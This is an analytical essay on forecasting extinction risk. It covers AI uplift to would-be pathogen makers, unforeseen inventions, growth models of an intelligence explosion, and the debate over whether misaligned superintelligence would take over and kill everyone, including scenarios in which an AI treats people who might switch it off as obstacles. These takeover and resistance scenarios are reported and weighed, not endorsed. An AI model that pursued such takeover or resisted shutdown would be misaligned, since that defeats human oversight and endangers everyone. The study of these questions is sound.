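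The signatories thought that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years, between 2034 and 2054. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes over most research thinking at the end of 2028. The remaining work would take 6 to 26 years without any speed-up. If AI made it five times faster, it would take about one to five years, so the organism could become feasible between 2030 and 2034. If AI made it only 1.5 times faster, the earliest date would be the end of 2032. These dates assume that people keep working towards mirror life. If nearly everybody with the necessary skills refuses to, the work may take much longer, and the main question becomes how many other people AI could help to do it.

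### Novices in the laboratory

The best direct evidence on wider access comes from a randomised trial reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

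The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure AI's effect on this outcome precisely. The 95% confidence interval for that effect ranges from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. Of those with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the analysis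 after seeing how few people had finished.

The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. AI gave them usable instructions for routine procedures, but it often made mistakes when they needed specific genetic sequences or materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

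AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on problems that didn't require laboratory work. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI was already supplying much of the knowledge but little of the practical skill.

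The AI models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. An estimate for novices today might start from a multiplier of 1.4 and allow for 3 or more. The tripling in the earlier illustration of wider access is therefore possible, but it is just above the range that Hong and colleagues found for the mid-2025 models.

For extinction, though, the most relevant evidence is probably about how much AI helps skilled and well-funded groups, rather than novices. The trial tested whether beginners could follow known procedures, and no known disease is likely to kill everyone. An extinction-level pathogen would have to be new, and designing one would take abilities that even experts may not have. Developers discuss how much AI helps skilled groups in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and risks. In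 its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

This is a company's judgement of its own product, and it could be wrong in either direction. If it is right, the danger from new pathogens has risen mainly because a small number of actors, governments and other large organisations, could do more. Governments are easier to deter than apocalyptic cults, but better at keeping a programme secret. An independent finding that a model could help experts design a new pathogen would be a stronger reason to raise an extinction estimate than a finding that it helped many more students grow cells.

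Published estimates of the extinction risk from engineered diseases differ widely. In a 2017 paper cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely but possible. Ord put the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century, which is a hazard rate of about 0.03% a year if spread evenly. Thorstad thinks Ord's figure is too high. RAND had difficulty explaining how a disease would reach isolated communities, which is a reason to agree with him.

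### Inventions that nobody can name

Any list of dangers includes only those that people have already thought of. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that don't exist yet are plausibly the greatest direct risk of extinction, since many of the most destructive technologies so far are recent. But forecasters will find this argument hard to use, because it can support almost any probability of extinction.

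Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, tries to make the problem more definite by separating what is physically possible from what AI could discover. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a spare month could build a device that would destroy the world. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, not on AI. If it is yes, the remaining questions are whether AI would find a recipe for the device, whether safeguards would keep it secret, and whether anyone would use it. Nielsen has found that quite a few scientists with broad knowledge of technology think such recipes are plausible.

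One of Nielsen's examples is ice-nine, a fictional form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more of itself, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. A common reply is that such a crystal would already have formed by chance if it were possible. Nielsen accepts that this makes an accidental ice-nine very unlikely, but the argument doesn't rule out a design too complicated to have formed by chance.

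Nature's record is therefore reassuring about a technology only if something similar has already happened in nature. Cosmic rays collide at much higher energies than particle accelerators can reach and the Earth is still here, which is good evidence that accelerators won't destroy it. The record is much weaker evidence about mirror bacteria, because they don't seem to have evolved anywhere. Nielsen also gives an example of life transforming the planet. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a way of using sunlight that released oxygen, which very likely poisoned many other organisms.

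Nielsen gives three reasons not to expect a conclusive argument about such dangers. A detailed description of how to end the world would itself be dangerous to publish. A convincing warning would lead people to avoid the disaster, so the warning would seem to have been wrong. And if people can describe a danger in full, discovering it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. These are good reasons not to treat the lack of a named example as proof of safety. But, as Nielsen points out, they would hold equally if no such technology were possible, so they can't justify a high probability that one is possible.

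Humanity's survival so far rules out only very high yearly risks of extinction. If new technology had carried a 5% chance of extinction every year since 1945, the chance of surviving eighty years would have been under 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 45%, and at 0.1% a year 92%. We therefore can't tell from this record whether the yearly risk is high enough that it would probably kill everyone within a century. Even this test is too reassuring, because people can only ever observe a record in which humanity survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on the much longer record of survival before modern technology, that the natural extinction rate is below 1 in 870,000 a year, but that record provides no evidence about inventions that didn't exist then.

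The most sensible approach is to give unknown inventions a separate line in the estimate and break it into the same parts as any other technology. To use invented numbers, suppose that over the next hundred year-equivalents of progress there is a 10% chance that people discover an unforeseen technology capable of worldwide devastation, a 10% chance that someone then uses or releases it before a defence exists, and a 20% chance that nobody then survives. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of extinction. With 1%, 2% and 5%, the result would be 0.001%, and with 50%, 30% and 50%, it would be 7.5%. None of these inputs is absurd, so an honest range for this line covers more than three orders of magnitude. Forecasters should say so if their overall conclusion depends on this line.

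The allowance for unknown inventions should also shrink when someone identifies one of the dangers it was meant to cover. A forecaster who first heard of mirror bacteria in December 2024 should have moved part of the allowance to them instead of adding a new risk on top. But the forecaster also had a reason to raise the allowance for the remaining unknowns, because the discovery showed that scientists could work towards such a danger for years before recognising it.

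AI would probably bring some kinds of unknown invention forward more than others. Nielsen expects it to make the most discoveries by thought alone in fields that already have accurate theories. Biology depends much more on facts that researchers can learn only by observation, such as how a particular immune system works. AI might therefore bring forward unforeseen dangers from physics, chemistry or computing more than those from biology, so the single speed-up factor for experimental science may be too low for this line.

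## Modelling the risk from rapid self-improvement

The self-improvement route leads to extinction only if three things happen. AI systems doing AI research set off an intelligence explosion, misaligned systems take control, and the takeover leaves nobody alive. The probability of extinction by this route is therefore

P(explosion) × P(takeover, given an explosion) × P(extinction, given that takeover)

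All three have to happen by the chosen horizon. A takeover without an explosion belongs on the separate line for gradual loss of control.

### The growth equation

Good's argument left open how much better each machine would be than the last, and how long it would take to build. Most recent models fill that gap with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The *returns parameter*, r, determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast.

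If r is 1, doubling capability (A) doubles the speed of progress. The next doubling requires twice as large an increase, but progress is twice as fast, so it takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes more, so capability keeps rising but its percentage growth slows.

The exact times come from adding up how long each small gain takes. For any r other than 1, the time needed to go from A to 2A is

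(2^(1−r) − 1) × A^(1−r) ÷ (k × (1 − r))

Starting from 2A instead of A multiplies this by 2^(1−r), so that is the ratio between one doubling time and the next.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the doublings take 4 months, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 14 months, so the model diverges at that point, with capability passing every finite level before then. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, so the doublings take 4 months, 4.6, 5.3 and so on.

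| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to 32-fold | Time to 1,000-fold | Time to a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 27 months | 81 months | 34 years |
| 1 | The same | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 11.2 months | 13.2 months | 13.6 months |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at the start. The first two doublings together take 6.8 months at r = 1.5, 8 months at r = 1 and 8.6 months at r = 0.8. Someone with rough measurements could easily mistake one case for another, and by the time the difference was obvious, the fastest explosion would be well under way.

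A first doubling of 4 months is fast but not absurd. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, so the example assumes that research starts out slightly more than twice as fast.

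### How r follows from the economics of ideas

The equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for technology as a whole also gives a value for r. It comes from the economist Charles Jones, and multiplying both sides by A turns it into

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research labour and δ is a constant. As before, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers never changed, r would be 1 − β, which is always below 1, and progress would slow down.

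AI researchers change this, because their number grows as AI improves. Let A be the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research, and let C be the computing power available. The amount of AI labour is then C × A, since doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra researchers speed up progress more than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

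With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, r would be −0.65 and an explosion would be impossible. But those values describe productivity across the whole economy. AI software improves far faster, which suggests that each percentage gain in AI software makes new ideas only slightly harder to find by comparison. The case for an explosion depends on β being much smaller for AI software than for the whole economy.

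Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined that case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether AI could accelerate its own progress through better software alone, with no additional chips, and concluded from past efficiency gains that it plausibly could. They measure returns as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, which is λ ÷ β. This ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent r is, but the two numbers otherwise differ.

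The difference matters to anyone borrowing an estimate. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with a central value of 1.2. If λ is 0.75, a ratio of 0.4 corresponds to an exponent of about −0.1, 1.2 to about 1.1, and 3.6 to about 1.5. The r = 1.5 in the worked example is near the top of their range. Someone who put 1.2 straight into the growth equation as the exponent, again with a first doubling of 4 months, would expect the model to diverge after 31 months, whereas the converted exponent gives 48 months.

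Davidson and Houlden also allowed for a jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and for a limit on how far software can improve. They guessed there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A large initial jump could cause a dangerous burst of progress even if progress then slowed, and an accelerating process could hit its limit before it got very far, so the chance of an explosion is not simply the chance that r is above 1.

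The data behind all these estimates are weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the returns for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The ranges are wide, extending both above and below the threshold of 1, and the article describes its measures of both research effort and results as very imperfect.

Cunningham and colleagues model rapid self-improvement by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds more algorithms. The strength of the second loop is the product of its steps. If a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Acceleration sustains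 itself when the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. On past evidence, the first loop's strength is below 1, so whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how much the second adds.

One analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It calculates that for r to reach 1, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate of the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%. That suggests r is currently below 1, but the analysis also presents evidence that the return is rising, and a model with a fixed r can't represent a feedback loop that strengthens over time.

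### More researchers or better ones

When A measures efficiency, the model describes more and more copies of the same researcher. Ord calls this a labour explosion and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

The distinction matters if AI can't do some parts of research at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

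Suppose people have to do 20% of research tasks, for instance judging which ideas are promising, and extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. With unlimited AI labour, all the human researchers could move to that 20%, but research would still be only five times as fast. It could speed up further only if AI became able to do more of the tasks. If each 1% improvement in technology cut the human share by 0.5%, technology would have to improve a hundredfold to bring that share from 20% down to 2%. An explosion could therefore stall for lack of good judgement while AI labour was still rapidly becoming cheaper.

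### Why generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI research happens in rounds. An AI has an idea, tests it, and helps to train a better model, which carries out the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*, and in August 2026 he showed that it determines whether capability can accelerate towards infinity.

If every round takes six months, only twenty fit into a decade. Each adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the decade is finite, however large the improvements are. A curve that becomes vertical needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly enough for the rounds to add up to a finite total. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also approach zero, but their total grows without limit, so they never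 produce a vertical curve.

A model of self-improvement can reach infinity in a finite time even if each gain is smaller than the last, as long as the rounds shorten quickly enough and the sum of the gains has no upper limit. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If their first doubling of computing speed took two years, they would then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. If this pattern continued, computing speed in the model would become infinite after four years.

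Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model never changed. Better methods of training a new model take months, and new kinds of chip-making machines can take decades.

In the example with r = 1.5, the tenth doubling would take five days and the twentieth about four hours. If each doubling required a new model, and no model took less than a month to produce, the doubling time would instead fall to a month by the end of the first year and stay there. Capability would still rise more than 100,000-fold within two years, so the lack of an asymptote would be very little reassurance to someone worried about losing control. Ord says that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

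His result is more useful as a warning about forecasts. Growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month would look like the start of a vertical curve, but could equally come from a process that never becomes vertical. The growth equation also leaves out intermediate possibilities, because any r above 1 eventually makes the curve vertical. If progress is proportional to A × log A instead, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical. Measurements over a limited period cannot settle which equation will hold later.

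Some measures of capability could also go to infinity harmlessly. METR's time horizon would become infinite if AI did the kinds of tasks in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were, even if it still couldn't do other kinds of thinking.

Ord expects that progress in an intelligence explosion would accelerate as AI took over the research and shortened the generation time, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. The limits of silicon chips, of today's neural networks or of the available training data might stop the growth, perhaps far below the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

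### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power, and an explosion in software wouldn't by itself add any chips. Whether this limit stops the self-improvement loop depends on how many experiments better thinking can replace.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose research starts with one unit of thinking and one of computing power, weighted equally, and AI then multiplies the thinking while computing power stays the same.

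| Thinking | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 1.9998 |

With σ at 0.5, research effort can never reach 2, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must still be larger than β. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as research advances, which they consider implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

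Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, and if companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have used much more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. These experiments became more expensive, because the models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

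The first estimate makes a software explosion plausible and the second nearly rules it out. Neither deserves much confidence, partly because there were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of that used for training. They concede that this in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

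A better guide may be whether researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed advantage like this moves the limit back only once. To keep moving it back, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed to run the AI researchers. They add that more capable AI could pay for more chips by increasing economic output. That feedback might restart a stalled intelligence explosion, though building factories and power stations would take years. Politics could also slow or stop an explosion that was technically possible. These uncertainties make a probability near zero or one for the first link very hard to defend.

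### From an explosion to a takeover

An intelligence explosion could end with AI that does what people ask, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it almost certainly wouldn't. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods and knowledge anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, without knowing what the numbers mean. They don't write its aims directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like sweet tastes and invented sweeteners without calories. They expect an AI's aims to differ just as unpredictably from what it was trained to do. They argue that AI that succeeds at long, difficult tasks will tend to pursue its aims persistently and work around obstacles.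 For nearly any such aim, they think, keeping people alive and free isn't the best use of the available resources, and people who might switch the AI off are an obstacle.

They then argue that a superintelligence would win, even if we can't predict how, just as a beginner playing chess against the best program can expect to lose without knowing what moves it will make. They also argue that developers would have only one attempt. Developers can test their safety method on an AI that is too weak to take over, but it has to work on the first AI that is strong enough, because nobody can correct a failure afterwards.

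The economist Robin Hanson had criticized an earlier version of this case in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that small changes in design can produce huge changes in ability. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would add a feedback loop that evolution never had, so one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

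Hanson replied that ability comes mainly from an enormous stock of knowledge and many small improvements, not from a few deep insights. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it a million times as effective, and he thought even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake everyone else. He saw no sign of so many powerful insights in AI research. He expected improvements to spread between competing teams, as they had after the invention of farming and industry.

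Events since 2008 have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Language models learn from a large amount of human writing, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, much as Hanson would have predicted. But one general design works for programming, mathematics and conversation, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. If Hanson is right about competition, a single rogue AI would face other AIs that could help people resist it, though this is less reassuring if those AIs were trained in similar ways and share the same flaw.

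In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson also listed what the fast scenario requires. An AI must find a far better way to improve itself than any before it, its owners must miss this for long enough, and its aims must change radically in a way that makes it willing to kill. He considers each unlikely, partly because owners have strong reasons to test and monitor what they sell. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the aims needn't change, because they would have been wrong from the start and would only become visible once the AI had the power to act on them.

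Paul Christiano accepts much more of the argument, as his 22% estimate for AI takeover suggests. But in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he disputes the claim that developers get only one attempt. He expects AI to become very useful for safety research before it can take over, and researchers to learn a lot from failures in weaker systems. He also thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience over many generations would plausibly have stayed friendly up to human intelligence and modestly beyond it.

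In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that evolution could influence people's aims only through their genes, whereas developers can inspect and adjust every part of an AI's network, reward exactly the behaviour they want, and run as many tests as they like. This is a serious objection to the comparison with evolution, but developers can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do. Nobody can yet tell from them whether an AI would stay obedient if it had the chance to take over.

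The main disagreement is about how much people can learn from systems that are too weak to take over. If good behaviour usually carries over to stronger systems, the 1% estimate looks reasonable. If an AI's behaviour changes once it can take over, good test results are weak evidence of safety, and Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is easier to defend. I find no experiment that settles this, because nobody should run a test that gives an AI a real chance to take over.

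Christiano's hope of learning from weaker systems is much more plausible in a slow explosion than in a fast one. Suppose each doubling of capability brings a new model, and a company tests each model for three months. In the example with r = 1.5, the second doubling takes less than three months, so the company would have to delay its models or release them before the tests were finished. With r = 0.8, the gap between models would always be at least four months, and it would grow.

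### From takeover to extinction

An AI that took control might not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over. Averaging over the possible outcomes, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

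Greenblatt starts from the premise that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a side effect of building industry on a scale that boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart for materials. But he thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

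He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive of this kind. It might care a little about people because of its training, or it might expect something in return from others who cared, such as aliens it met later. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, several AI systems might be racing one another, or the AI might simply never get round to something so unimportant to it. That leaves a chance of roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and suffices. After allowing for stronger motives, and for AI that doesn't want to expand quickly, he arrives at these figures:

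| Cause of death | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AI specifically wants to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

These add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. The figure in the last row is small because an AI could kill many people to seize power without killing everyone. A weaker AI might release a pandemic to improve its chances, but an overwhelmingly powerful one might not need to.

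Greenblatt's 25% counts extinction caused by the takeover within 300 years of it, so a forecaster whose horizon is 2100 should use a somewhat lower number. The reduction may be small, because rapid industrial expansion would probably kill people early if it killed them at all, but he doesn't break the figure down by date. He also counts people as alive if the AI scanned them into computers with their consent, and as dead if it rewired their minds without their consent until they were effectively different people.

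Greenblatt's 85% chance that an AI would care at least slightly is the most disputable input. A commenter on the notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts this chance at no more than 10% to 15%. The commenter argues that developers who could make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover. Replacing 85% with 15% cuts the chance of a slight but sufficient motive from about 70% to 12%, and extinction becomes the most likely result.

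Levin makes a different objection in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He argues that people are unlikely to die passively as industry grows around them, because they would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and thinks outcomes in between are much less likely. Greenblatt's average of 50% deaths could reflect such a split, which is another reason not to infer extinction risk from expected deaths.

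Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreement about these numbers shouldn't change what people do, since a takeover would be terrible even with survivors. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to prevent takeover, but the numbers matter when comparing extinction risks, because going from 25% to 95% makes the estimated risk from rapid self-improvement almost four times as high.

### Multiplying the links

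The following sets of numbers are illustrations and represent nobody's published view.

| | Explosion | Takeover, given an explosion | Extinction, given that takeover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.125% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 5% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81% |

The high result is 650 times the low one. The takeover link contributes the most to that gap, differing by a factor of 19 between the two sets, compared with 9 for the explosion link and 3.8 for the extinction link. Most of the mathematical work is on the growth equations, but a good answer about takeover would be more useful to someone choosing between these results.

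The picture is different for someone who starts from the middle set and changes one link at a time:

| Link changed | Result with its low value | Result with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 1% | 9% |
| Takeover | 0.6% | 12% |
| Extinction | 5% | 19% |

Changing the probability of takeover could still lower the estimate most, but the probability that takeover leads to extinction could now raise it most. The low set in the table could give a lower estimate, because it uses the same 25% for extinction as the middle set. A forecaster who thought an AI that took over would almost always spare some people could give an estimate well below 0.125%.

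Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. A forecaster who takes the probability of an intelligence explosion from one source and a general estimate of AI takeover from another may break this rule without noticing, because the general estimate also covers futures with no explosion, in which AI may be much weaker and easier to control.

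Averaging each link before multiplying can cause a large error. Suppose a forecaster thinks the high and low sets of inputs are equally likely to be right. The average of their results is 41%. But if the forecaster averages each link first, the inputs become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the product is only 15%. The second calculation ignores that an explosion would be evidence for the high set. The high set makes an explosion nine times as likely as the low set does, so after an explosion the forecaster should give the high set a 90% chance of being right. The chance of takeover would then be 86% instead of 50%.

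The American election forecaster Nate Silver made an estimate of this type in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied these to get 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who had survived five stages would surely have had a better than even chance at the sixth. Yudkowsky has used the example to warn against dividing a risk into many steps and assigning each a moderate probability.

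Some dependence comes from the events themselves. A faster intelligence explosion leaves less time for testing, which makes takeover more likely. It may also produce an AI so powerful that it can take over without killing many people, which would make extinction during the takeover less likely. If the commenter on Greenblatt's notes is right, takeover would mostly happen in worlds where developers had failed to make AI care about people at all. The chance of extinction given takeover would then be higher than we would estimate from the general chance of building an indifferent AI.

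## Checking whether rapid self-improvement has begun

The self-improvement route depends first on the chance of an intelligence explosion, and by late 2026 direct evidence about that chance had come from inside AI companies. Some of it covers how much AI research AI does, some covers how fast AI improves as a result, and a little covers whether that pace keeps rising. Only a pace that keeps rising would be an intelligence explosion. A company could hand most of its research to AI and progress no faster than before. If its pace doubled once and then held steady, it would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, but without an explosion.

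### AI's share of the research

The most detailed figures on AI's share of research come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. Its index rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

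Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which an AI would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude chooses the topics of a quarter of Anthropic's research.

Anthropic compiled the index, which is still a prototype, from Slack messages and other internal records. It used its own models to rate the tasks, so Claude was in effect rating its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this problem and the lack of any standard method. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for rating errors to explain, but it would be a mistake to compare the 26% with another company's figure.

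OpenAI has announced a milestone instead of a percentage. On 6 September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people also had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, on which it claims "strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

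Both companies sell the systems they describe, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if their figures are accurate, they don't show that research has sped up.

### Why AI's share can rise faster than the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 40 of them writing code, 25 waiting for experiments to run, and 35 deciding what to try and checking the results. AI then takes over the coding and finishes it in 4 days. It now does 40% of the work, and the project takes 64 days, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. But if people need an extra 36 days to check the AI's code, the project takes 100 days again, even though AI's share of the work has risen from zero to 40%.

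Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the total time.

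AI's share of the work can also rise because people give it tasks they would never have paid a person to do. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If many of them were running experiments with little chance of success, they would raise AI's share a lot but not add much to progress.

AI's share of the research might also grow without speeding up progress because ideas get harder to find. A company needs more research effort each year just to progress at the same rate, and it used to get that effort by hiring people and buying chips. If AI now supplies the extra effort, it is preventing a slowdown, which matters a great deal to the company but doesn't show up as faster progress.

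### The public trend in capabilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best guide to the pace of AI progress for people outside the companies. In Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, or about 16 points a year. The pace therefore stayed roughly steady while Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

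Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI is very unlikely to have caused this by taking over AI research, since Claude's share of the code at Anthropic was still in the low single digits, in percent, at the start of 2025. A new training method or a burst of investment can also speed up progress, so a jump in pace is weak evidence of self-improvement unless someone can rule out those causes.

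A steady slope is also weaker evidence against self-improvement than it looks. The index has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. The index is also a poor guide to unreleased models.

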